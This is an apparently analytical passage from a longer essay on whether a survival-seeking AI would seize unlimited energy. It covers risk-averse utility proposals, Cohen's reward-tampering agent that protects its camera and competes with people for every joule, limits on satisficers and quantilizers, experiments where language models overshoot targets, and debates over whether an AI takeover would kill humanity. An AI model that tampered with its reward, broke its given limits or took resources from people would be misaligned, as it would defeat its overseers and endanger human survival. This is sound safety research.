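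One commenter offered Lučiūnas a more careful version of the argument. If an agent learns by exploring, expects some undiscovered states to be extremely valuable, and does not expect unknown states to be mostly bad, it might well seek power to reach the valuable ones. This is plausible, but it applies only to agents built that way.

### What could give a real AI unbounded utility

Designers could give an AI unbounded utility directly, by telling it to maximize a count of theorems or paperclips. Developers instead train today's language models on examples and rewards, and the models' attitude to risk is mostly a by-product of that training.

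In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game for dollars. An AI that maximized expected money would pay any price. At one setting for randomness, 26 models named a finite sum, with a median of $10, and at the other, 25 did, with a median of $20. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, most models bid its exact expected value, $21. Many therefore seem to have offered more for the limited game than for the unlimited one, although the unlimited one is at least as good. These models do not appear to be fanatics or to have a stable attitude to risk, and their hypothetical answers may not predict how they would act.

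Reward training can make agents less careful. *TAP* (2026) gave agents tasks in which acting at once was usually harmless and quicker than checking first, but caused harm in around 10% of cases. Before training, the agents sometimes checked. Training on average reward gradually removed this habit, because the rare harm hardly affected the average. On one set of tasks, all three models ended up breaking the safety rule in almost every case where it mattered. This is recklessness about small risks, and the experiment does not show that average-reward training also produces fanaticism, the pursuit of small chances of huge gains.

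Some researchers want to train the opposite attitude on purpose. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers make AIs value each extra dollar less than the one before. Their main example is an AI whose utility from wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This function never exceeds 1. The AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of owning the universe, because $394 already yields 98% of the function's maximum value. People could therefore pay it small sums not to rebel. If it starts with nothing, a 10^-20 chance of a fortune of any size is worth about 10^-18 dollars to it.

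Thornley and MacAskill argue that a clever AI would have no reason to abandon such preferences, even though they look foolish. The AI satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can trick it into a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Repeating a gamble many times would not change its mind either, because if it dislikes each of a set of independent gambles, it dislikes the whole set. This is a good answer to the claim that rationality leads an AI towards fanaticism, but the AI would still make the strange choices that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

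The proposal acknowledges that the AI would cooperate only while it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI powerful enough to be almost sure of winning would rebel, whatever its attitude to risk. The hope is that weaker AIs can help make the stronger ones safe.

An AI could also value money only up to a limit while valuing years of life without limit. Thornley and MacAskill have a partial answer. If an AI wants paperclips without limit and knows that resources turn into paperclips at a steady rate, it will want resources without limit too. Training it to be cautious about resources should therefore also change how it values paperclips. The same might hold for years of life, but only if the AI sees energy during training as the way to get them.

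Developers can safely test only small gambles, but the argument from endless survival concerns the largest possible one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to be cautious when the stakes were low, then raised the stakes by up to 98 orders of magnitude. The model chose the safe option 2% of the time before training, and between 39% and about 70% of the time after it, depending on the training method. That is a large change, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a model that still gambles about 30% of the time is not safe.

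In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried teaching the attitude through descriptions instead of worked examples. They wrote short statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if the statements were always in front of them. When they changed the form of the questions, the best versions of two models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples. With the other two models, the older methods did as well or better, and one model became too cautious.

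All four models also became more inclined to prefer sooner rewards. The researchers did not intend this, and an employer might not welcome it. But an AI that cares mainly about the near future has less reason to want endless life, so this side effect, if it lasted, would weaken step 1 as well as step 3.

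## Step 4: whether more energy always buys more safety

An AI could want to live for ever and still leave most of the world's energy alone, if a modest amount made it as safe as it could be. Step 4 is the claim that no amount is enough. The best-known defence of this claim comes from research on AIs that learn from rewards, and it works just as well for an AI with a finite future.

### An agent that guards its reward

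In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn more of them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask whether a capable enough program would always find a way to shortcut its reward signal. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a very advanced one probably would.

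In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers hope the agent will improve the world to raise the number.

The agent's past rewards may have matched the number on the box or the number the camera saw. These have always been the same number, so the agent can't tell which explanation is right. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper. After that, the agent does best by making sure the camera always sees a 1 and nobody can interfere.

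Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that "more energy can always be employed" to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. The agent would therefore compete with people for every usable joule on Earth. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that if the agent could cut its risk of losing reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so, however much energy that took. He says people have a sense that using energy is bad in itself, but it is unclear how anyone would build that into an agent.

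Cohen argues that even if the agent rewrote its own memory so that the reward always read 1, it would still have to secure the computer, because somebody could switch it off the next day. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that its habit would not impair its thinking.

In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking up explanations for its rewards. It must plan rationally when it is unsure, including by running experiments when the answers are worth having. It must find the camera explanation reasonably plausible from the start, and it must lose little by running experiments. It must be possible for an agent to take over the world if it has enough ways of acting. Finally, an advanced agent must be likely to beat a weaker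 one in any contest it can win, which matters because people would try to stop it.

Cohen doesn't think all six hold for every AI. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and a wire, so the program would never test the second. He has also designed an agent that does not plan in the way the argument requires. He also discusses giving people a button that marks a reward as false. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. But each added complication makes the camera explanation less plausible, and he wants researchers to find out whether enough of them could rule it out.

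Cohen's interviewer raised an objection from Alexander Turner, whose theorem about keeping options open was discussed in step 1. Turner argues that a trained agent does not aim at reward. Training selects some behaviours over others, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the dogs need not know they are being bred. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can succeed only by using the score to work out what each game requires, so it has to treat the score as information about its goal, and it can tamper with that information.

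This is a good answer for an agent that cares only about scores. But an agent could use the score to learn what its designers want without wanting the score itself, just as people can know that heroin would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Training would determine which kind of agent an AI becomes, and the argument does not settle which it would be. Step 4 does not depend on the answer, though, because even a theorem-proving AI with no interest in reward would need to protect its computer from comets.

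### Goals that are never quite finished

An AI with a modest goal might also keep using energy. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) retells Bostrom's example of a factory AI that has to make one million paperclips. The AI makes and counts them, but cannot be completely sure that it counted correctly. Making more paperclips raises the probability that there are at least a million, so it makes more. If the goal is exactly one million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, so the AI instead builds more and more computers to check its count. These could eventually use up everything within reach.

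This AI has bounded utility, since nothing could be better for it than a million paperclips. Bounded utility weakens step 3, but it doesn't make the AI stop seeking more resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly in *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with many easily satisfied goals would still prefer to use all the resources in the universe if just one of its goals could not be satisfied. They compare this to a person who wants only so much oxygen but also wants a better world, and so always wants something more. A goal that the AI could never be sure it had achieved, or a thing that it wanted to defend until the end of time, would have the same effect. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a particular car red could spend more energy checking the colour and preventing anyone from repainting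 the car.

They think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied. That is plausible, but a large collection of goals is also more likely to include one that conflicts with stripping the Earth. An AI that wanted both a red car and a living rainforest might or might not burn the forest to guard the car, depending on how much it valued each, as in the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model.

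Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against taking comfort in an AI that can be satisfied. It might be satisfied only with a whole galaxy, or it might worry that people would build a rival. Even if it needed just a few solar systems, it would start with ours.

None of these arguments requires endless survival. Cohen's example covers a million years, and the factory AI worries about a count it has already made. Step 4 therefore looks much stronger than steps 2 and 3. But an AI that would always prefer a little more safety might still give up very little for it, and these arguments do not show how much it would give up.

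### A toy model of defence

A simple model can put numbers on this. It is only an illustration, and its formula does not come from data on real dangers. Divide the future into periods of equal length, and let the hazard, the AI's chance of being destroyed in a period it has survived up to, be

h = exp(−e / e₀)

Here e is the energy the AI spends on defence in that period, and e₀ is a constant that sets the price of safety. Every extra e₀ cuts the hazard to about 37% of what it was. An AI that spends nothing is certain to be destroyed in the first period, and one that spends 10e₀ has a hazard of about one in 22,000. The chance of surviving n periods is

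(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

For an AI that wants to last 1,000 periods and spends the same amount in each, the model gives these results:

| Energy per period | Total energy | Chance of lasting 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5e₀ | 5,000e₀ | 0.12% |
| 10e₀ | 10,000e₀ | 95.6% |
| 20e₀ | 20,000e₀ | 99.9998% |
| 30e₀ | 30,000e₀ | 99.99999999% |

More energy always adds some safety, as step 4 claims, but the gains shrink quickly. Going from 10,000e₀ to 20,000e₀ adds 4.4 percentage points, while the next 10,000e₀ adds only about 0.0002 points.

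How much energy the AI spends on defence therefore depends on what else it could do with that energy. Suppose that e₀ of energy spent on theorems is worth a millionth as much to the AI as surviving all 1,000 periods. It will spend about 13.8e₀ per period on defence, which gives it a 99.9% chance of surviving all 1,000 periods, and the rest on theorems. If theorems were worth a thousand times less, it would raise its defence spending only to about 20.7e₀ per period.

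This restraint wouldn't help people if the AI always had another theorem to prove, because it would use the remaining energy for that. Once the camera registers a 1, Cohen's agent has no use for energy except defence, so it uses every joule it can get for defence, however little safety each one adds.

Surviving for ever is much harder. The AI has a chance above zero of doing so only if the hazards from all periods add up to a finite sum. Using the same amount of energy every period can't achieve this. At 10e₀ per period, for example, each period adds 1 in 22,000 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit and the AI is certain to be destroyed eventually.

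Spending has to keep rising. If the AI spends 2e₀ ln t in period t, the hazard in that period is 1/t². Starting from t = 2, the chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

The AI's chance of still existing after period n is (n + 1)/(2n), which approaches one half. If it spends only half as much, e₀ ln t, the hazard is 1/t and that chance becomes 1/n, which falls to zero.

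The successful plan uses a total of about 11,800 e₀ by period 1,000 and about 25.6 million e₀ by period 1,000,000, and the total grows without limit. A finite store of energy would not be enough, because the AI could only make it last forever by reducing its energy use per period towards zero, and the hazard would then climb towards 100%.

In the model, extra energy raises the chance of any finite lifespan, but no finite amount of energy raises the chance of endless survival above zero. If the AI can only ever reach a finite amount, an extra galaxy does not improve its chance of surviving forever. Step 4 then holds only for a very long life, which is a problem for an argument about endless survival.

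### What the model leaves out

A defender of step 4 can object that, in the model, the AI has to rebuild its whole defence in every period. A real AI could build a comet shield once and keep it. Suppose that the hazard depends on all the energy the AI has ever put into defence, and that nothing it builds wears out. Putting 20e₀ into defence once then gives it a 99.9998% chance of lasting 1,000 periods, which would take 20,000e₀ if it had to rebuild its defence each time.

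To have an even chance of surviving forever, the AI would have to raise its total investment to 2e₀ ln t by period t. This total has no limit, but it grows extremely slowly, reaching about 55e₀ after a trillion periods and about 460e₀ after 10^100. An AI with defences like these would technically need unlimited energy, but it would hardly ever need to add more. Real defences wear out, though, and every repair takes energy.

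Defence might also get cheaper as the universe cools. Go back to the version in which the AI pays in every period, but let the price of safety fall from e₀ to e₀/t². The plan that gives an even chance of endless survival then uses a total of only about 1.9e₀. A finite store would be enough, just as in Dyson's scheme for endless thought. (A price that fell as e₀/t would fall too slowly.)

How much less energy an AI needs to protect itself in a colder universe depends on the danger. Watching for threats and computing a response could take less energy in the cold, although under a cosmological constant there is no further saving once the AI has cooled to the temperature of the horizon. Pushing a rock aside takes as much energy in a cold universe as in a warm one. But the far future will probably have fewer rocks on collision courses, and the AI may not need to use much energy on dangers that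 disappear by themselves.

Using more energy may not reduce some dangers at all. One is the decay of a false vacuum, because the bubble it creates would arrive without warning. Suppose the chance of this is 1% per billion years, the upper limit that Turchin cites. An AI that had removed every other danger would survive for 100 billion years on average, with an even chance of lasting 69 billion years and a one-in-23,000 chance of lasting a trillion. If it had only cut the other dangers to a combined 0.01% per billion years, it would average 99 billion years, so using unlimited energy against them could add only one billion more.

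Making copies of itself might help the AI a little. Once the expansion of the universe has carried two copies beyond each other's cosmic horizons, a bubble that destroys one can never reach the other. But if each of a billion isolated copies faced the same 1% risk, the last would still be gone after about 2 trillion years on average. A danger that stays at a fixed level eventually destroys all the copies if their number is finite, so here too more energy can delay the AI's destruction but gives it no chance of surviving forever.

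Getting more energy can also be dangerous for the AI. In the model, an AI that already spends 10e₀ per period should fight for another 10e₀ only if its chance of being destroyed in the fight is below about 4.4%. If it already spends 20e₀, the threshold for another 10e₀ falls to about one in 500,000. The safer the AI is, the more cautious it should be about getting more energy. Cohen accepts a version of this. He says that once his agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, actions that nobody has tried become less attractive because something might go wrong.

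Gans models a related danger using a "jungle" economy, where nobody has property rights and a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. A paperclip AI starts with no power and can spend resources to gain some. If each increase in power always brings in more resources than it uses, the AI ends up with everything. Gans then assumes that an AI can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specializes in gaining it. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and would keep all the resources, so an AI that foresaw this would never switch it on.

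This result depends on the specialist having a different goal. A paperclip AI that could build a specialist devoted to paperclips, or improve itself directly, would face little risk. Gans acknowledges that his approach can't rule out the destruction of humanity.

Cohen also doubts that rivals would do much to restrain an AI. Two AIs of similar strength could share one comet shield, since it would protect the rewards of both. He expects them to cooperate and exclude people. This seems right for shared dangers such as comets, but each AI could also endanger the other, and the energy one uses to protect itself from its rival may make the rival less safe.

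### What would make an agent stop

The obvious remedy is to penalize the AI for using energy, by subtracting something from its utility for every joule. In the toy model, with a penalty of one millionth of the value of survival for each e₀, even an AI with no other use for energy would stop at about 13.8e₀ per period. But the designers would have to measure the energy, and Cohen's agent could interfere with an energy meter as easily as with a camera. It could also persuade another machine to use the energy for it. If endless life had unlimited value to the AI, as in step 3, no finite penalty would deter it from pursuing a real chance of living forever.

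A deadline might limit an AI's use of resources, but only if it ends the AI's interest in the task. Cohen thinks an agent interested only in its next five rewards would not behave as his argument predicts, because experiments would take up too much of the time it cares about. Taking over the world to collect five rewards would hardly be worthwhile either. But setting a delivery time does not guarantee that the AI will lose interest afterwards. An AI told to deliver a sandwich by noon might use all the energy it could find that afternoon to make sure it had delivered one.

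Designers could also tell the AI to stop when the result is good enough. Economists call such an agent a satisficer, as opposed to a maximizer, which always seeks the best result. A satisficer aiming for a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 periods would need about 11.5e₀ per period and would have no reason to use more. The threshold has to apply to the probability of success as well as to the goal. The factory AI had a modest goal but kept going to make itself as certain as possible that it had met it.

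Accepting a fixed probability of success does not limit an AI's energy use if its goal has no end. In the toy model, an AI that would settle for an even chance of living for ever still has to use 2e₀ ln t of energy in each period t, and the total grows without limit.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the originators of the aestivation hypothesis, has objected more generally that satisficers may become maximizers. Suppose an AI will accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. One such plan is to build a maximizer with the same goal, or to turn itself into one. A maximizer would very probably succeed, so the plan meets the threshold, which doesn't limit how much energy the maximizer would use.

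Armstrong's objection shows that a threshold alone doesn't guarantee restraint. The likelihood of the bad outcome depends on how the AI chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it finds, it may well pick something simple, such as buying the sandwich from a shop. If designers make it prefer the acceptable plan that uses the least energy, building a maximizer looks much worse, but they then have to measure energy again.

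A more radical approach is to limit how hard the AI searches for the best plan. Jessica Taylor, whose paper Cohen recommends, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by expected utility, then picks at random from the top portion, say the best 10%. An action that a person would take one time in a billion can therefore come up at most one time in 100 million. The quantilizer would almost never take over the planet to fill a factory order, because people almost never do.

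This protection weakens if the AI makes billions of choices or has to do things no person could do. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about quantilization, short-sighted agents, risk-averse agents, and agents trained to imitate people. But the proposals can be combined. If an AI had a short horizon, a threshold and a penalty for using energy, all three would have to fail before it behaved like Cohen's agent.

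### Language models that overshoot a target

A limit in the instructions is useful only if the AI follows it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two older language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, would keep to such limits. Each model did every test ten times, with 100 steps per run.

In the simplest test, a model had to keep one quantity close to a target despite random changes, much as a body regulates its temperature. Both models mostly managed this. They did worse with two quantities, each with a target of 100. The instructions described the targets, and after every step the model saw a reward that fell if a quantity went too high or too low.

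In one run, GPT-4o mini began overshooting one of its two targets at step 8. From step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and the additions kept growing, with a few interruptions, until it added 325 units in a single step. It finished 10,978 units above the target. The other quantity stayed close to its target almost throughout. In another run, the same model kept both quantities near 100 for about 40 steps, then let one drift to 227 above its target.

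Another test had no upper targets. The model could collect up to ten units per step, divided between two goods. Each extra unit of a good was worth less the more of it the model already had, so the best plan was to keep the two roughly balanced. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it collected ten units of the same good at every step. It ended with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other.

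Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that once a model started behaving this way it usually didn't recover, even with plenty of room left in its memory for the conversation. Some runs went well to the end. The researchers give no overall failure rate, partly because averaging would hide the pattern in individual runs, so the worst examples don't show how common the problem is.

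They suggest several explanations. The models may fall back on a habit of maximizing learned in training, or they may repeat the pattern of their own recent answers. The second explanation fits the worst run well, since a model that has just written 15, 20 and 25 may write 30 because it comes next in the series.

Overshooting the target lowered the runaway models' reward, so a reward-maximizing agent like Cohen's would have stopped. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a capable AI would gather energy to make itself safer. They are better evidence about the proposed remedies, because they show that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then ignore it. Reminding the models to balance the two goods helped considerably, but in one run with the reminder GPT-4o mini still finished with 1,105 units of one good and 125 of the other.

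## Step 5: how much energy there is to take

Step 5 is the claim that an AI that always wanted more energy would find it. Most of the supply is sunlight and starlight, which the AI could use without any new physics.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) adds a higher level for all the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could still reach. At the low end of this scale, humans now use 633 billion billion joules a year, or about 2 × 10^13 watts, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026).

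| Source of energy | Power in watts | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Present human use | 2 × 10^13 | |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 8,600 times |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.2 billion times |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 100 billion times |
| All the stars in reachable galaxies | 4 × 10^46 | 1 billion times |

Catching all the sunlight that reaches Earth would be an enormous building project, but people already know how to make solar panels. Collecting the Sun's whole output would take engineering that nobody has tried, though it would break no known law of physics. The last two rows also require machines that work throughout journeys of thousands to billions of years. The number of reachable galaxies depends on how the universe expands, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) warns that new cosmology could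 change such scenarios dramatically.

No AI could collect the power in the last row all at once. Even travelling at the speed of light, it would need 30 billion years to reach half of those galaxies. Starlight is only part of the supply, though. Ord notes that matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass-energy as light, far more than a star releases by burning. But about 98% of the matter within reach is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas between the galaxies that may be too thin to collect.

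### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a civilisation could go from one square kilometre of solar panels to capturing the Sun's whole output. Their plan is to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun, based on an idea Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. Automatic machines would dig up Mercury, launch the material into space and turn it into collectors, which would beam back power for more digging.

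They assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them, that a tenth of the delivered energy goes into launching material, and that half the planet is usable. Turning a load of rock into working collectors takes five years. The first few rounds achieve little, but the power grows exponentially, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes.

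In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls it conservative to assume that planets would be taken apart, and daring to assume that super-strong materials would make this unnecessary.

The swarm could then power the launch of probes to other galaxies, each carrying a 30-gram device that builds copies of itself on arrival. The most energy-intensive version uses 15-tonne probes that travel at 80% of the speed of light and brake with fusion rockets. Sending two of these to each of about 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output. If the device weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launch would take 11,400 years, which is still very short by cosmic standards.

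Nobody has built a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the assumptions that people will eventually manage anything nature does and that they can automate any task they can perform. They point out that an acorn is already a small solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns.

They consider dust one of the weakest points in the plan. If a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light hit a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram, the collision would release as much energy as a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies. By their formula, ten times as much dust would raise that number to about 700 trillion. This would probably confine an AI to nearby galaxies, but it could still use the Sun's energy.

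### How long growth could last

Steady growth gets from present energy use to the Sun's whole output surprisingly soon. If use starts at D and grows by a fraction r every year, it reaches the Sun's output L after

t = ln(L/D) / ln(1 + r)

years. The Sun's output is about 1.9 × 10^13 times present use, and the natural logarithm of that is 30.6. At 3% a year the climb takes about 1,035 years, and at 15% about 219. Nachtrieb and Smith treat growth as continuous, which replaces ln(1 + r) with r and gives about 1,020 and 204 years.

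Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% growth rate from the recent rise in AI's electricity use but apply it to all human energy use. AI accounted for 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024, but starting from AI's own consumption would delay the date by only about 40 years. Whether 15% growth could continue for two centuries matters much more. Nachtrieb and Smith list things that might slow it, including rising electricity prices and more efficient computers.

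Beyond the Sun, the speed of light soon limits exponential growth. If stars are evenly spread, 3% annual growth in energy requires the radius of the occupied region to grow by 1% a year. When the radius reaches 100 light years, the region's edge has to move at the speed of light. At 15% growth, this happens at only 20 light years. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, growth would reach these limits about 1,340 and 240 years from now, respectively. An AI could keep expanding after that, but its energy supply would grow at most with the cube of time.

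On Earth, waste heat sets a much earlier limit. Almost all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but fusion plants and power beamed from orbit add new heat. The rate at which a planet radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its temperature. On this basis, Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth in energy use of 3% a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 333 years, and growth of 15% a year would do so in 67.

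People would be in trouble long before that. Starting from today's average surface temperature of about 15 °C, the same reasoning gives these rough figures:

| Warming from waste heat | Energy use compared with today | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 85 times | 148 | 30 |
| 10 °C | 890 times | 226 | 45 |

These figures leave out greenhouse gases and the extra water vapour that a warmer atmosphere holds, both of which would add to the warming. An AI that did not care about people could tolerate a much hotter planet than humans can, or move its machines into space.

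### Why the reachable total is finite

The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much energy an AI could ever reach, however long it travelled. In the standard model, the distances between far-apart galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. On a map of where the galaxies are today, a beam of light will then cross only half as much distance in each 12 billion years as in the 12 billion before. Like the halving energy requirements in step 2, these distances add up to a finite total, so the beam never stops but covers only a finite part of the map. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now will never reach galaxies that are currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. (Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that their fastest probes could reach 4.1 billion galaxies,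 a lower figure partly because they count only bright ones.) *A Map of the Universe* gives a similar limit, based on how much expansion stretches a galaxy's light on its way here. A galaxy is out of reach if its light arrives with more than 2.69 times its original wavelength. Ord's figure is 2.8.

An AI that wanted all its energy in one place could gather even less. It could fetch matter only from within half the distance, because the matter has to travel back, and that leaves around 2 billion galaxies. According to Science News, the astrophysicist Dan Hooper has proposed that an advanced civilisation would collect stars from other galaxies before the expansion carries them away. In about 150 billion years, nothing outside our own group of 55 galaxies will be within reach.

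If dark energy weakened only slightly as the universe expanded, Dyson's scheme might work, but the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. That limit would disappear if the expansion permanently stopped accelerating, as might happen if dark energy faded away. Ord doubts that even this would give anyone unlimited energy. Most matter may decay before a traveller arrives, leaving scattered particles that take more energy to collect than they provide. In a large enough universe, an expanding civilisation would also eventually meet other civilisations on every side.

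### Drawing energy from the expansion

An AI confined to a finite number of galaxies might still have an endless supply of energy if it could draw it from the expansion of the universe. Harrison (1995), in *Mining Energy in an Expanding Universe*, describes a way to do this in principle. A winch is fixed to a massive body, and its line is tied to a smaller body billions of light years away. As the universe expands, the smaller body recedes and pulls out the line, turning the winch, which can drive a generator. According to the online discussion *Mining the Universe's expansion?*, Harrison found that the yield is limited if the expansion is slowing and unlimited if it is speeding up.

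This need not violate the conservation of energy. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Anders Sandberg explains that energy conservation depends on the laws of physics being the same at every moment. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, space can change over time, and an expanding universe generally has no fixed total energy to conserve.

When distances in space double, the wavelength of light crossing it doubles too, and every photon loses half its energy, which does not reappear anywhere else. If dark energy has constant density, a region that doubles in volume contains twice as much of it. Energy is still conserved within any small region, however, and these changes in total energy do not by themselves give an AI usable energy.

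Harrison called the winch's output "nascent" energy, meaning that it had not previously existed in any identifiable form. Folger reports in *The Ultimate Free Lunch* that the astronomer Martin Rees disagreed. Rees thought the energy came from the expansion, which would slow down slightly, as a horse does when it pulls a cart. Harrison replied that, by his calculations, tying more bodies together would make the expansion speed up.

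The line pulls because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. *Solutions to the tethered galaxy problem in an expanding universe*, by Davis, Lineweaver and Webb, considers a distant galaxy that is held at a fixed distance from an observer and then released. In a universe with a cosmological constant the galaxy moves away, but in other universes it need not. If dark energy faded, the line would stop pulling on the winch.

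Harrison also ignored the mass of the line, which turns out to be crucial. MacLaurin (2019), in *Cosmic cable*, includes it. He studies spacetimes that look the same at every moment to an observer who stays in one place. An empty universe with a cosmological constant is one of these, and ours will come to resemble it if dark energy never changes. In such a universe a form of energy conservation holds after all. The winch pays out cable towards the cosmic horizon, and the far end is lost for good. If the cable moves slowly, each kilogram yields

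E = c²(1 − V)

joules. Here c is the speed of light in metres per second, and V is the rate of a clock at the far end compared with one at the winch. V falls from 1 at the winch to 0 at the horizon, so a kilogram of cable can yield almost its whole mass-energy, 9 × 10^16 joules, but never more. The winch would be an extremely efficient way to use up matter, and an AI would have only a finite amount of matter to use.

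Real materials would yield far less energy. In MacLaurin's formulas, the energy from each kilogram of cable equals the pull on the winch divided by the mass of a metre of cable, so the cable's strength limits how much energy it can provide. A strong steel cable of constant thickness would snap before it provided more than about 250,000 joules per kilogram, far less than burning a kilogram of wood releases.

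Ord notes that if anyone could extract dark energy directly, it would far exceed every other source, because the total amount of dark energy keeps growing. But direct extraction would be possible only if our vacuum is a false one, as discussed under step 2.

### How little is enough to harm people

An AI could endanger people without using other galaxies or even most of the Sun's energy. Waste heat equal to about a tenth of the sunlight reaching Earth would be enough to cause the 10 °C of warming in the table. Taking the sunlight itself would be worse. Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, but a complete Dyson swarm would take that too unless the AI deliberately left a gap.

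In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to leave a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach Earth, so the biosphere would freeze. Whether it actually froze would depend on where the swarm sent its waste heat, some of which could warm the planet if the swarm were inside Earth's orbit. But this heat would arrive as infrared radiation, which plants cannot grow on, so crops would fail either way. Soares adds that an AI might get rid of people to stop them building a rival.

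Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should work out how much an AI would gain. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. The main drawback for the AI of sparing people would be delay, because industry expanding as fast as possible would wreck the climate. He thinks keeping Earth habitable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year.

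Ord's figures fit this estimate. Every year, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, and Christiano's whole range corresponds to delays of two days to five years. The loss is still large in absolute terms, since a month's delay puts about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach.

Christiano concludes that the important question is whether an AI would care about people even slightly, for or against. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people spend far more than that on things most of them hardly care about. An AI with a similarly weak preference for human survival would leave people alive. The Benson-Tilsen and Soares theorem in step 1 has the same threshold.

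He did not mean this to be reassuring. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, mostly for other reasons. If several AIs were fighting, a lead of a few days might decide which of them got most of the universe, so a delay that barely mattered to them as a group could be disastrous for one of them. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to control them, or an AI might want the Earth in particular.

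Soares answered that his post was about an AI that did not care about people at all. He thinks that making an AI care even a little is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. An AI with a slight interest in something like humanity might also replace people with a version it preferred, much as people who protect wild places might still alter them to suit their own tastes. This is a serious difficulty for Christiano, because it doesn't help that keeping people alive would take few resources if the AI would rather use those resources for something else.

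Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed with Christiano and answered the point about rival AIs. He argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that the guards would use little energy even compared with people's bodies. All human bodies together run on about 8 × 10^11 watts, or two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, first estimated a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half of people. He called the original figures extremely rough.

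Christiano's reply works only if the AI weighs its preferences against one another in the ordinary way. Under step 3, any increase in the chance of endless life outweighs every finite good, including a slight wish to keep people alive. If an extra billionth of the universe's resources raised that chance at all, the AI would take it, unless killing people put its own survival at greater risk.

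## How much the unproven physics counts against the argument

The simplest way to hold the unproven physics against the argument is to multiply. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

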